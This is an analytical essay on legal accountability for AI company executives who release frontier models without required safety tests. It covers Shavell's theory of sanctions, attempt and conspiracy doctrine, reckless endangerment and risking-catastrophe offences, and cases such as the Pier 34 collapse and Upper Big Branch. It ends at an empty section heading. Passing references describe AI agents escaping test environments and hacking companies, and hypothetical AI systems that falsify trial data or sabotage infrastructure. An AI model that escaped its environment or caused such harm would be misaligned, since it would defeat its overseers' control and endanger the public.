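If a chief executive puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, the threat of 20 years in prison amounts to an expected sentence of less than a day. An executive who considers disaster impossible has no reason to think about the penalty. Executives who see little or no risk are also the most likely to skip a test, so the threat is weakest for those who most need deterring.

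The leaders of AI companies may hold this belief even though some have publicly warned about AI. Weil notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous in general can still feel sure that their own next release is safe, especially when a competitor is about to release something similar.

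A developer that estimates a low risk may also be right, since it knows far more about its model than any official does. If it is right, a conduct-based offence would punish it for a harmless decision. This is the most serious objection to punishing conduct before any harm occurs, and much of Shavell's work on sanctions is about when it applies.

### Shavell's comparison of sanctions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that should determine the choice between making people pay for harm and regulating their conduct: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) extends the comparison to other methods, including criminal enforcement, and classifies them by the type of sanction, the stage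 at which the law steps in, and who enforces it.

A later book chapter along the same lines, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), includes a numerical example. An act gives someone a benefit worth 50 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth it for society. If the state imposes a penalty only when harm occurs, the person must have at least 500 to lose for the penalty to deter them, because 10 per cent of 500 is 50. If the state penalises the act every time, they need only have 50 to lose.

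The gap is much bigger for rare disasters. Suppose that releasing a model without the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and that the early release is worth $2 billion to the developer. A penalty after the disaster deters the developer only if it has at least $2 trillion to lose, and only a handful of companies are worth that much. If the state fines the release itself, any fine over $2 billion is enough, provided the developer is certain to pay it. If the state catches only 30 per cent of offenders, the fine has to be about $6.7 billion.

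Shavell prefers sanctions based on harm when the state doesn't know how dangerous an act is. If it doesn't know how likely anyone is to step on an exposed live wire, he would have it wait and penalise the injury, which is evidence that the wire was dangerous. Waiting is also cheaper. He guesses that pursuing dangerous behaviour in general would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as pursuing only accidents. But when the state knows more than the person acting, as with an insecticide that only officials know to be carcinogenic, he favours stepping in before harm occurs.

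The cost of enforcement should be manageable for frontier AI, since there are few developers and each makes only a limited number of major releases. A harder problem is that officials generally know less than the developer about an unreleased model, which counts in favour of waiting for harm. But a developer that has skipped a required test doesn't know how dangerous the model is either, and the state can require a test without knowing that, as long as it knows the test is worth its cost.

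Shavell similarly argues that regulators can reasonably require hotels to install sprinklers but are badly placed to judge how much wood a hotel should keep in its basement. A compulsory test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is more like the sprinkler rule, whereas a ban on releasing any "unreasonably dangerous" model would require officials to weigh the details of each case, as a rule about the wood would.

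Rules like a sprinkler requirement deter only the conduct they list. Weil argues that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a developer can follow every known best practice and still release something catastrophic. A developer that passed the required test but had private doubts would not be breaking a law against skipping tests, though it might still worry about liability for harm. This is a good reason to have both conduct rules and liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, similarly concluded that neither method is necessarily better and that using them together is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape being sued or be unable to pay.

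### Civil penalties for risky conduct

Nothing so far shows that the threat has to be criminal. The $6.7 billion fine in the example could be a civil penalty, and a large developer might well have the money to pay it. Shavell would use monetary penalties first, because prison is expensive for society, and add prison only where those penalties cannot deter enough. If prison is also not enough, he would turn to prevention, such as refusing a nuclear plant permission to operate.

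van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, take a similar view. They would rely mainly on safety regulation, backed by penalties for companies that don't comply, with criminal sanctions in egregious cases. Lawsuits over harm would fill the gaps, since they cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid damage greater than its own worth. Even those lawsuits lack a settled basis in some places. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for AI liability rules in Europe after the withdrawal of a proposed directive on the subject.

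The best reason for going beyond fines is that the company pays the fine while an individual makes the decision. The chief executive might gain personally from an early release and leave shareholders to bear the penalty. A personal fine would help, but only up to the limit of her wealth, and the company might find a way to compensate her, whereas it could not serve a prison sentence for her. Legislators may also be unwilling to set fines in the billions for an omission that has hurt nobody. These reasons support keeping a criminal offence in reserve for deliberate or reckless breaches by people with the power to prevent them, but not making every missed deadline a crime.

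### Baker and Tsetis

In an autumn 2026 opinion piece, the economist Dean Baker called criminal liability for AI executives the "simplest route" to controlling AI companies. *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (Baker, 2026) argues that drunk drivers go to jail because they hugely increase the chance of an accident, and that the same standard should apply to companies that press ahead without proper safeguards.

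Since drunk driving is a conduct-based offence, the comparison supports creating one for AI. Baker's hypothetical cases, however, all involve harm. In them, an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, falsifies clinical trial data so that a bad drug is approved, or destroys a bank's records. He thinks existing laws can deal with such harms if prosecutors are willing to use them. He also thinks such disasters are millions of times more likely than extinction. If so, the threat of punishment for causing harm is stronger than it looks in the 1 in 1,000 example.

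The one real incident Baker describes fits the drunk-driving comparison better. A mistaken AI report led the US Navy to send helicopters to board a Chinese cargo ship that it wrongly believed was carrying parts for Iran's nuclear programme. Someone checked the information and the Navy called the helicopters back in time, which Baker attributes to luck. An offence that requires harm would not apply here, however reckless the people who deployed the system had been. In an earlier column, *The Big Whine* (Baker, 2026), he also wrote that countless AI catastrophes short of extinction would almost certainly wipe out the company responsible. Shavell would expect the threat of damages to fail in that situation.

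Tsetis (2026), in the Fortune article *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, comes closer to describing a conduct-based rule, because the acts he lists need not hurt anyone. Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, says executives should face personal consequences if they release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public.

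Tsetis argues from his own experience that personal liability makes a company's leaders worry about what is missing from their testing checklist. If he is right, a law that punished only skipped tests would lose much of this benefit, and legislators would do better to punish leaders for knowingly taking a serious risk. He leaves others to decide whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

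## Why attempt and conspiracy do not reach unintended harm

Criminal law can already punish people before they cause harm. Attempt and conspiracy apply to nearly every serious crime, and prosecutors use them to convict bombers and poisoners who never hurt anyone. But both offences depend mainly on what the defendant intended to bring about, and the chief executive who cancels the biological weapons test intends only to release a product.

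### Attempted killing

Under the definition in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, believing that an act might cause a result is not enough for attempt, which requires a purpose of causing the result or a belief that the act "will cause" it.

English law reaches much the same position by a different route. Section 1 of the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", done "with intent to commit an offence". The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains in *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) that to be guilty of attempting a crime defined by a result, the defendant must intend that result, even if the completed crime requires less. A man who means to injure his victim seriously, but not to kill, commits murder if the victim dies but not attempted murder if the victim survives.

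Therefore, nobody can attempt the kind of manslaughter that might apply to an AI disaster, because that crime is killing without meaning to. If the defendant did mean to kill, the charge would be attempted murder. Open Casebook quotes the criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler, who finds it illogical that anyone could "intentionally commit an unintentional crime".

An attempt depends on what the defendant intends, and it need not endanger anybody. In one of the Law Commission's examples, two people are guilty of attempted murder because they set fire to a house to kill a man who, unknown to them, is already dead. The Commission also opposed any defence for a would-be killer who shoots so badly that nobody is in real danger. By contrast, a court cannot convict an executive of attempted murder for knowingly putting a million people at risk without intending to kill them.

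### A 10 per cent chance of disaster

Suppose the chief executive writes in her diary that the untested model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, then releases it anyway. If people die as a result, it would be hard to call their deaths unforeseen. But could a court treat foresight of such a risk as intent?

Someone who foresees a 10 per cent chance of causing harm almost certainly does not intend that harm under the law of attempt. Some definitions extend intent beyond purpose, but only to results the defendant regards as more or less inevitable. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission, in a draft code for Washington, required a belief that the result was "practically certain". The Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Attempt* covers conduct "intended or known to cause" the result. In England, jurors may infer intent if the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain. The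 Law Commission gives the example of a man who plants a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance on it. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die, so he is guilty of attempted murder if the bomb fails to go off.

The size of the possible disaster does not affect whether someone is guilty of attempted murder. If an executive releases a model with a 10 per cent chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. She still cannot be guilty of attempted murder if she does not want anyone to die, although someone who is practically certain of killing one person can be. The odds do not matter if the defendant wants people to die, so an executive who released the same model in the hope of a massacre could be guilty even if she thought it had only a 10 per cent chance of working.

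A prosecutor might try the Model Penal Code's rule that awareness of a high probability can count as knowledge. That rule applies to existing facts, so it would help if the executive were 90 per cent sure, when she released her model, that it could guide a novice through making a pathogen. But the Code requires practical certainty for future results, such as someone using the model to kill.

There is a good reason not to count foreseeing a risk of harm as intending that harm. A surgeon may perform an operation that has a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient, because the patient will probably die without it. If foreseeing that risk counted as intent, the law would treat the surgeon as intending to kill. Recklessness deals with this better because it also depends on whether the risk was justified.

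The diary would still be strong evidence of recklessness in a manslaughter trial. But if the chief executive's estimate is right, nine times out of ten there will be no disaster and so no manslaughter trial.

### Agreeing to release a model

She is unlikely to make the decision alone. Suppose she, the head of product and two directors agree to release the model untested, and all four have read the diary. They have not conspired to kill anyone, because none of them has the purpose of promoting a killing. Just Security notes that the specific intent American conspiracy law requires is hard to show for developers of generative AI, because the tools have so many legitimate uses.

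The prosecution of the delivery company FedEx shows how hard it can be to prove knowledge and intent, even when a company has been warned. In 2014, the US Department of Justice charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute controlled drugs, alleging that it had kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after officials told it about them. The judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. Four days into the trial, the Department dropped the case without explaining why.

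In England, the Criminal Law Act 1977 defines conspiracy as an agreement on a course of conduct that, if carried out as the parties intend, "will necessarily amount to or involve" an offence. The four executives intend to put a model on sale and make money from it. They could carry out this plan exactly as intended without anyone dying, so their agreement does not necessarily involve killing.

The executives' willingness to accept deaths is not a conditional intention to kill. English law does recognise conditional intentions. In *R v Saik* (2006), Lord Nicholls said that people who agree to rob a bank if the coast is clear have conspired to rob it. Unlike those robbers, who have decided to commit the crime if the condition is met, the executives have not decided to kill anyone under any condition.

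### Colorado's exception

In Colorado, a person can be guilty of attempted reckless manslaughter. In February 1981, John Thomas took a pistol to the flat of a man his former girlfriend had accused of raping her. When the man later ran, Thomas fired three shots and hit him twice. Thomas said that two of the shots were warnings and the other was an accident. The jury convicted him of assault and attempted reckless manslaughter, but an appeals court overturned the second conviction because it thought recklessness was incompatible with the intent an attempt requires.

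The Colorado Supreme Court restored the conviction in *People v. Thomas*. Justice Lohr (1986) wrote that attempt required intent to carry out the risky act, not intent to cause a death. Thomas meant to fire the gun, and the jury had found that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk of killing someone. Lohr also argued that such a person is hardly less dangerous than someone who chooses to kill. The opinion acknowledged that the Model Penal Code would require more, but Colorado's attempt statute is worded differently. According to Open Casebook, the rule probably exists only in Colorado.

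On this reasoning, a Colorado prosecutor could have charged the chief executive on the day of release, because she meant to release the model and knew the risk.

Justice Dubofsky agreed with the result because Thomas had come close to intending harm, but she was uneasy about how far the rule might extend. Her example, like Duff and Marshall's, was a driver who takes a bend on the wrong side of an empty road. She cited a commentator who thought legislators should create specific offences for risks like this and leave the law of attempt unchanged.

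The court took up her concern in 2018 in *People v. Griego*, reprinted by FindLaw. Isidore Griego had a long record of arrests for drunk driving. Police caught him once after he swerved over the centre line and again when he was asleep at the wheel with the engine running. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to kill "any and all members of the public in his vicinity". He was sentenced to four years in prison, but the Supreme Court held that the evidence was insufficient because an attempted reckless killing must endanger an "actual, discernible person", not just the public at large. The majority feared that without this requirement, prosecutors could turn almost any case of speeding or distracted driving into a felony.

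Justice Coats, dissenting, thought this made guilt depend on luck. A drunk driver on a busy road disregards the same risk whether or not a pedestrian happens to come close enough to be hit. He seems right about blame, but the majority had a fair point about traffic offences.

*Griego* probably makes *Thomas* of little use in AI cases, because the danger from an untested model is spread across millions of strangers, none of whom a prosecutor could identify on the day of release. The executive might even have been easier to convict if she had endangered a single identifiable person.

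### The English petrol bomb case

England has a narrower exception. Four men threw a petrol bomb from a moving car, and it hit a wall near six other men. Prosecutors charged the four with attempting to commit arson while reckless as to whether they endangered life. LawTeacher's *Attorney General's Reference No. 3 of 1992* (2019) reports that the trial judge acquitted them because there was no proof that they intended to endanger anyone. The Attorney General referred the point to the Court of Appeal, which held that it was enough that the men intended to damage property and were reckless about endangering life.

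The offence does not require anyone to be in danger, so this was not an attempt to cause unintended harm. In *R v Sangha* (1988), a man set fire to a mattress in an empty flat, in a building designed to stop fire spreading. He argued that nobody had been at risk, but the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for the completed offence. The only result the offence requires is damage to property, which the petrol bombers intended. Their recklessness about life was a further part of their state of mind. The ruling in their case therefore does not change the rule that a person cannot attempt manslaughter by taking a risk. Recklessness has also featured in conspiracy cases. LCCSA's *R v Mir & Anor* (1994) records that, for a conspiracy to damage premises by fire and endanger life, the court applied a subjective test of recklessness, based on what the defendants themselves foresaw.

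For some years it was unclear whether the petrol bomb ruling would stand. It had followed *R v Khan* (1990), an attempted rape case, but in a 2014 money-laundering case the Court of Appeal held that a person who attempts a crime must intend every element of it. *Pace and Rogers and the mens rea of criminal attempt* (2014) urged the Supreme Court to adopt that view and overrule *Khan*. In *R v Pop* (2026), however, the Court of Appeal declined to apply the money-laundering decision and held that *Khan* remains good law, as Red Lion Chambers' *Case in Focus* (2026) reports. The chambers, whose barrister represented the losing side, doubts that the wording of the 1981 Act required this outcome.

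The petrol bomb case suggests how a legislature could bring the 10 per cent executive within the law of attempt. Parliament could make it a crime to release a frontier model while reckless about whether this endangers life. If officials then stopped the executive on the morning of the launch, she would have intended the release and been reckless about the danger, which should be enough for an attempt.

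### Attempting to skip a test

The problem of intent is simpler still if the law bans releasing a frontier model without the required test, because the chief executive intends to do just that. If officials block the release as she gives the final order, she has attempted the offence, and the prosecution does not have to show that the model was dangerous. One bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has its own clause on attempts.

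Conspiracy applies earlier. Cancelling the test a month before launch might count as mere preparation, but once she and the head of product agree to release the model untested, they have conspired to break the law. (American federal law usually also requires one of them to do something to further the plan, and cancelling the test would do.)

In English law, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 refers to "an act", and the Law Commission thinks courts would probably read this as excluding omissions. The law of attempt might therefore not cover an offence of failing to test a model by a deadline, though it could cover releasing an untested model, which is plainly an act. The Model Penal Code's definition of attempt expressly includes omissions.

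Conspiracy can also require knowledge where the full offence requires only suspicion. Saik, who ran a currency exchange, admitted suspecting that money he handled came from crime. Suspicion was enough for the laundering offence itself, but the House of Lords quashed his conspiracy conviction because he did not know where the money came from. If a law required testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, executives who only suspected that their model exceeded the threshold might commit the full offence by releasing it untested, but not conspiracy by agreeing to release it. The Law Commission thought the knowledge requirement too generous to defendants and recommended changing it.

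### The Upper Big Branch mine

American prosecutors used conspiracy in this way against Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy. In April 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had found more than 500 safety violations there in 2009, and Blankenship received daily reports of violations.

Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, by pushing for more coal while denying managers the staff and time they needed to comply. They also charged him with conspiring to obstruct inspectors and with misleading investors and regulators about safety. They did not charge him with killing anyone. In December 2015, the jury convicted him of the safety conspiracy and acquitted him of everything else. He received the maximum prison sentence of one year and a $250,000 fine.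 An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

The prosecutors did not have to prove that Blankenship caused the explosion or foresaw it, and the agreement would have been a crime even if no miner had been hurt. They also did not have to show that he ordered particular violations. The appeals court approved an instruction that allowed jurors to find wilfulness if he had recklessly disregarded whether his conduct would lead to violations. A similar law might apply to an AI executive who never cancels a test but keeps setting release dates that the testing team cannot meet. But prosecutors probably would not have spent more than four years building a case against Blankenship if nobody had died.

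His sentence was short because he was charged with breaking rules. Under federal law, conspiring to commit a misdemeanour can be punished no more severely than the misdemeanour itself, and Congress had set a maximum of one year for a first wilful breach of a mine safety standard. Gary May, a superintendent at the mine, received 21 months, longer than his chief executive, because he had pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct inspectors, which is a felony. If legislators made releasing an untested model a misdemeanour, federal prosecutors who charged executives with conspiring to do it would face the same limit on the sentence, whatever the executives believed about the chance of disaster.

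## Reckless endangerment and the crime of risking a catastrophe

Many American states also make it a crime to knowingly take an unjustified risk with other people's safety, even if nobody is hurt. These crimes require neither an intention to harm anyone nor a broken safety rule. They are a much better fit than attempt or conspiracy for an executive who releases a model despite seeing a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

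Duff treats attacking people and endangering them as different kinds of wrong. An attack shows hostility because it aims to harm someone, even when the attacker is a contract killer who has nothing against the victim. Endangering people shows a lack of proper concern for them, whether the offender accepts the risk or fails to notice it. English and American law have a general crime of attempt that covers failed attacks, but in 2005 Duff found no equally general crime of endangerment in either.

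### The Model Penal Code's offences

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code defines *reckless endangerment*. It covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place" another person in danger of death or serious injury (quoted in Stark 2019, *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*). Typical examples are firing a gun into the air in a crowded street and fleeing the police with an unwilling passenger in the car. The offence is a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in jail. Some states use narrower wording, such as New York, which requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk" of serious physical injury (FindLaw, *Reckless endangerment in the second degree*).

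Section 220.2 covers larger disasters. Causing a catastrophe is a felony and an outcome-based offence, while risking one is a misdemeanour and a conduct-based offence. A person commits the risking offence by recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe "in the employment of" fire, explosives or other listed dangerous means. The list includes floods, avalanches, collapsing buildings, poison gas and radioactive material, and ends with "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". It is also a misdemeanour for a person to recklessly fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a catastrophe, if they know they have a legal duty to take them or if their own act threatened it.

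The Code grades endangering a whole city no more severely than endangering one passenger. Pennsylvania copied the wording closely but made risking a catastrophe a third-degree felony (FindLaw, *Causing or risking catastrophe*), which carries up to seven years in prison.

Other states have moved further from the model. The Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* lists bacteria and viruses among the dangerous means, which would fit an engineered pandemic, but it is an outcome-based offence. New Jersey has a conduct-based offence with no list of means. The New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005), a model jury instruction, requires proof only that the defendant recklessly created a risk of widespread injury or damage. "Widespread" can mean serious injury to as few as five people.

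### The Philadelphia pier collapse

The leading case on risking a catastrophe is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eli Karetny* (2005). Michael Asbell and Eli Karetny ran a nightclub and a banquet hall on Pier 34 in Philadelphia. According to the prosecution's evidence, engineers told them in 1995 to rebuild the pier. The two men paid for cheaper work to stabilise it and soon stopped monitoring it because of the cost. In 1999 an engineer found that the pier had moved about an inch and a half and again recommended monitoring. Asbell replied that monitoring would not uncover anything he did not "already know".

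On the morning of 18 May 2000, a marine construction expert told both men that the pier would probably collapse between 8 and 9 o'clock that night, when the tide went out. Karetny, worried about an upcoming bar mitzvah, had employees cover the gaps in the deck with steel plates, a rug and large flowerpots. The nightclub opened as usual, and at about 8 o'clock it fell into the Delaware River, killing three women and injuring 43 other people.

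Prosecutors charged both men with involuntary manslaughter, 43 counts of reckless endangerment, risking a catastrophe, failing to prevent one, and conspiracy. The trial judge dismissed the charges of risking a catastrophe and conspiracy. He accepted that there was evidence of recklessness but thought the men had not used any of the listed dangerous forces. The state's highest court restored both charges, which together carried up to 14 years in prison (Soteropoulos, 2005, *Felonies restored in pier collapse*).

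The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a "means" does not have to be on the statute's list or be dangerous in itself, as long as it could cause a catastrophe. In an earlier case, a dropped cigarette had been enough. But the court also indicated that "employment" requires more than letting a pier decay. Asbell and Karetny had kept the club open, continued to advertise it and hidden the cracks, and a jury could treat all this together as employing a dangerous means. The court ruled before trial, so it did not have to decide whether the men were guilty.

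A person can commit the offence of risking a catastrophe even if no catastrophe happens. In *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), as summarised by ELR, the defendants dumped hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. They were guilty even though the government had contained much of the pollution. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model had helped a group to start growing a pathogen could not argue in its defence that the police had arrested the group in time.

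Releasing and marketing a model looks much like opening the nightclub. Cancelling the biological weapons test is more like cancelling the pier's monitoring, which helped show that the owners were reckless but probably would not have counted by itself as "employment" of a dangerous means. A developer that left an alarming finding out of its published safety report would be acting like the owners when they covered the cracks with flowerpots. A developer that never released the model would have a better defence, unless its internal use of the model endangered people outside the company.

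The pier case gives little guidance on unlikely disasters, however, because an expert had told the owners almost exactly when the pier would fall.

### What counts as a substantial risk

The Model Penal Code leaves open how large a "substantial" risk has to be before ignoring it counts as reckless. The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000) is helpful here. Nathan Hall, a ski lift operator and former racer, skied straight down a bumpy slope at Vail, lost control and killed a man named Allen Cobb. A lower court dismissed the manslaughter charge because skiing too fast is not more likely than not to kill someone. The Supreme Court sent Hall to trial. It held that the chance of harm can be well below 50 per cent and that judging whether a risk is substantial means considering both the likelihood of the harm and its magnitude. (A jury later convicted Hall of criminally negligent homicide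 but not of manslaughter.)

The court's example was someone who loads one bullet into a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The risk is substantial although the chance of death is only 1 in 6. Suppose a developer releases an untested model, believing it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is one-sixth for the revolver and 100 for the release, which is 600 times as many.

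If "substantial" refers to probability alone, the release is probably not reckless. Most people would not call a 1 in 10,000 chance substantial, so a court would acquit without considering why the developer took the risk. This reading prevents the law from punishing people for creating remote dangers, which nobody can avoid doing. But it would also allow someone to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying a city to win a bet.

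Weighing probability against gravity, as the Colorado judges did in *Hall*, makes the release look much worse than the revolver. But *Hall* does not settle the matter, because the judges were comparing death with minor harm, not one death with a million, and their example still involved a fairly high probability. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths also has awkward results. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to eight expected deaths, 48 times the figure for the revolver. No jury could tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, and an imaginative prosecutor could find risks that small in almost any virus laboratory.

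A third approach drops "substantial" as a separate requirement, so that recklessness depends only on whether the risk was justified. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan favour this approach, arguing that taking even a tiny risk can be reckless if the person has no good reason for it. Stark would keep a minimum level of risk, so that people do not have to answer in court for trivial dangers, but thinks the minimum could vary with what is at stake.

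| What "substantial" depends on | 1 in 6 chance of one death | 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths | Role of the developer's claimed benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability alone | Substantial | Probably not | None, because the charge has already failed |
| Probability and gravity | Substantial | Substantial, unless the law sets a minimum probability | They may justify the risk |
| No separate requirement | Reckless if there was no good reason | Reckless if the benefits do not justify it | They decide the case |

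The middle reading seems best for an offence of risking a catastrophe. Legislators who made it a crime to risk a catastrophe presumably wanted courts to consider how bad the catastrophe would be. A statutory minimum probability would exclude the one-in-a-billion cases. Duff uses a more practical standard when defining endangerment, under which a risk is significant if it gives someone a reason to act differently or take precautions. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is clearly a reason to run a safety test, though Duff does not offer this standard as the threshold for a crime.

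### Large benefits as a defence

A risk is reckless only if it is also unjustifiable, so the Colorado Supreme Court would acquit a surgeon whose operation had a 75 per cent chance of killing a patient who would certainly die without it. An AI developer could similarly argue that 100 expected deaths are justified if it expects its new model to save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research.

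But the developer must justify the risk it took by skipping the test. The Colorado judges warned against describing conduct too generally, since driving a truck is not reckless but driving one with failing brakes on a highway may be. Suppose the test would take two weeks and let the developer remove 90 per cent of the danger. Waiting would lose about 38 lives and save 90. Skipping the test is therefore unjustified, even though releasing the model untested looked better than never releasing it.

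Under a more optimistic forecast, in which the model would save 10,000 lives a year, a two-week delay would mean about 385 more deaths, and skipping the test would be expected to save lives on balance. A developer who expected large enough benefits could justify almost anything this way.

A jury would have good reasons to resist this argument. The surgeon's patient stands to gain from the operation and has normally agreed to it, whereas the people who might die in a pandemic have not agreed to the risk. The developer also has a financial interest in its own forecast. If a competitor would deliver the same medical advances a few months later, the only real benefit is having them those few months sooner. Where the law already requires the test, legislators have presumably decided that it is worth the delay.

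The American Law Institute measures recklessness against what a law-abiding person would do, so a defendant who sincerely believed the risk was worth taking can still be convicted. Stark points out that any other rule would excuse some of the worst risk-takers, who care so little about other people that extreme risks seem reasonable to them. But the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the defendant also count under the Institute's definition, so a developer with solid evidence that its model was about to cure a common disease would have a real defence.

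### Fears that experts dispute

The calculations so far have relied on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Stark argues this is not always fair. To be reckless, a person must believe a risk exists, and Stark would normally also require that belief to be reasonable.

Stark borrows an example from the philosopher Alexander Sarch in which a woman phones a film studio and threatens, as a joke, to drug everyone there to death. She thinks she may cause a panic, but she sounds exactly like the cartoon character Tweety Bird, so anyone listening would think she wanted to hug everyone to death. If her guilt depends only on the risk she believes she is taking, she is guilty of recklessly risking terror or serious public inconvenience, which Stark thinks may be too harsh.

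If the offence required actual danger, she would be acquitted, but so would people who were merely lucky. In the English case of *Parker*, a lodger set fire to a sofa, hoping the council would rehouse his landlady. He argued that he had endangered nobody because the people next door turned out to be away. Stark assumes for the sake of argument that Parker thought they might be at home. Stark would convict him because that belief would have been reasonable.

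Alexander and Ferzan object that only the defendant's own belief can provide a standard. With complete information, every harm is either certain to happen or certain not to, and they see no principled way to choose which facts a "reasonable" estimate should leave out. Stark, drawing on the philosopher John Oberdiek, answers that the relevant risk is the gravest one that a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence available to the defendant at the time. Stark adds that this requirement could acquit people whom Alexander and Ferzan would convict, but could not lead to any additional convictions.

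Under Stark's rule, the executive who wrote "10 per cent" in her diary could defend herself by calling experts to testify that her fears were unfounded. If the jury agreed, she would not be reckless about a 10 per cent risk. Stark makes an exception, though, for people who overestimate a risk that was still too high to take. If a reasonable estimate was 1 in 10,000, the jury would have to decide whether taking that risk was reckless. Prosecutors would therefore need evidence about the model as well as the diary. Oberdiek's standard would help them where experts disagree, because it uses the gravest reasonable estimate rather than the average one.

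An executive who honestly sees no risk has a complete defence, however unreasonable her belief, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk and none of the Model Penal Code's offences of endangerment or risking catastrophe punishes mere negligence. But jurors do not have to believe her. The Colorado judges allowed jurors to infer what Hall knew from his training as a ski racer, and a company that employs specialists to test for biological weapons would struggle to claim that nobody had thought of the danger.

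### Charging a frontier developer today

One advantage of reckless endangerment is that the Model Penal Code does not limit it to particular dangerous means. But the offence concerns danger to "another person", which is a weakness when the risk is spread across many people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that killed a million people, spread evenly around the world, would give each individual about a 1 in 80 million chance of dying. Prosecutors in the pier case could bring 43 counts because 43 people had been injured, but on the day a model is released they would have no victim to name. In *Hall*, the court accepted a risk of death to people generally, but that was a homicide case with a victim, and in *Griego* the same court later required a discernible person for an attempted reckless killing.

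Danger may also be hard to prove. The words "may place" suggest that nobody has to be in actual danger, and Stark reads them that way. But in *Commonwealth v. Trowbridge* (1978), a Pennsylvania court held that an apparent ability to cause harm was not enough. A charge might therefore fail just because nobody had established whether the untested model could help make a pathogen.

A catastrophe offence avoids the need to name a victim, but an AI model is not much like a flood or an avalanche. A pathogen is a harmful substance, but the plotters would be the ones using it. The prosecutor would therefore have to rely on the phrase "any other means". Asbell and Karetny argued that this phrase covers only things similar to the rest of the list, and that courts should resolve any doubt in the defendant's favour. They lost in Pennsylvania, but courts in other states need not follow that decision.

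Pennsylvania's list also mentions people who provide licences or permits to transport hazardous materials. A prosecutor could cite this as evidence that legislators meant to include people several steps removed from a disaster. The defence could reply that legislators named those people because the general words did not already cover them. This argument does not arise under New Jersey's offence, which has no list and does not mention "employment".

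The larger obstacle is that no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. Courts are most comfortable punishing dangers that resemble ones that have already killed people, so a judge who has seen a dangerous car chase will easily recognize the danger of a boat chase. The expert who warned the pier's owners could tell them that "old piers do collapse" and that part of one across the river had recently done so, but no expert can yet point to a pandemic that a language model helped cause.

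A prosecutor's strongest case would present the release as shoddy work on a safety-critical product, like building a bridge with substandard steel. The company's own capability threshold would show that it had been warned, as an engineer's report might for the bridge, and the previous model's test results would show how close the danger was. Incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other companies would help show that developers do not fully control their systems. In New Jersey, the prosecutor could argue that the release risked serious injury to five people, without mentioning mass death or human extinction.

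The best defence would be that the law has never treated releasing software as a crime of this kind. When California and New York passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, they chose published frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. It would be strange if the same conduct had already been a felony under a statute about fires and floods, and a developer could fairly complain that it had no warning of such a broad reading. The defence could add that the danger depends on strangers deciding to commit murder, and that they might be equally able to do so with a rival's model.

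A charge that frontier AI development as a whole endangers the public would probably fail, because a jury would have to settle a scientific dispute about the future and the benefits of the whole technology would count as justification. The prosecution would have a much better chance against one company that released one model after its own tests had shown serious danger, particularly if it hid the results. The case against the executive who cancelled the test falls between these two. She knew about the previous model, but the prosecutor would still need good evidence of what the new one could do.

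Prosecution may now be easier in England. In 2022, Parliament replaced the common law crime of public nuisance with section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act. The offence covers anyone who intentionally or recklessly creates a risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it, without a reasonable excuse, and carries up to ten years in prison. It is not limited to listed dangerous means and does not require an identifiable victim. Its best-known use so far has been against climate protesters who blocked roads.

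## Knowing endangerment in US environmental law and the W.R. Grace trial

Under the Model Penal Code, reckless endangerment carries at most a year in jail. Three American environmental statutes allow up to 15 years for *knowing endangerment*, even if nobody is hurt. But the prosecutor has to prove more, because the defendant must have known that the danger existed, not just that it might exist.

### The three statutes

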